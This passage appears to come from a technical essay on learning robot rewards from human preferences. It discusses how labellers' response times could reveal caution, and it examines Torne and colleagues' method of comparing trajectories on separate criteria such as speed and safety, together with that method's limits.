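Response times can also help distinguish caution from clear perception. A labeller who requires a lead of only two, but whose glimpses favour B 73% of the time, also chooses B with probability 0.88, so the logistic model gives this labeller the same β as the more cautious one. But this labeller needs about 3 glimpses on average instead of 19.

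The studies of robot trajectories described so far did not use answering times to learn rewards, so they provide no human evidence for this idea. Videos also make it harder to apply, because labellers spend part of the answering time watching the clips. They may decide halfway through a clip, or wait for the end out of habit. The program would have to assume that the remaining time reflects the difficulty of the comparison, rather than a distraction, a slow mouse or hurrying to finish. It would also need to estimate how much evidence each person requires, which may change during a session.

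### Separate questions for separate criteria

Torne and colleagues let labellers name the criteria that matter to them, such as speed, safety or neatness, and compare two full trajectories on each one. A single network takes the video and the name of a criterion and returns a reward, so it can learn that "fast" and "efficient" have similar meanings. The method still uses a sigmoid to model the comparisons on each criterion.

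Asking about one feature at a time removes the trade-off from the question. In the cup example, people say that A is faster and B is safer, without having to decide whether 10 cm/s of speed is worth 10 cm of distance. They should make fewer errors because each answer requires only one judgement. Separate questions also prevent the cycles that arise when people decide different pairs by different features.

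Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a real Franka arm and two simulated tasks. They report that it performed 38 percentage points better than methods that learn from success labels or overall preferences. This is encouraging because people judged the behaviour of physical robots. But the method also trains a different kind of policy, which takes a target score for every criterion as input instead of maximising a single reward. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from clearer answers. The comparison also doesn't measure whether people followed the sigmoid more closely on each criterion.

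The method assumes that people can judge each criterion independently of the others, and that the criteria they name cover what they care about. A labeller who dislikes a jerky movement may also rate it as less safe. Each extra criterion also requires another answer about the same pair.

The larger difficulty is that separate answers don't show how much each criterion matters. The cautious person and the hurried person both say that A is faster and B is safer, even though they want different things from the robot. Torne and colleagues let the user decide what matters by setting target scores when the robot runs, without retraining it. But the program standardises the scores for each criterion, so one unit of speed and one unit of safety need not matter equally to anyone. If a robot has to choose without a user to set the targets, someone must still decide how much speed is worth how much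 safety. A few overall comparisons would provide that information, but people would again have to judge trade-offs that they find hard.
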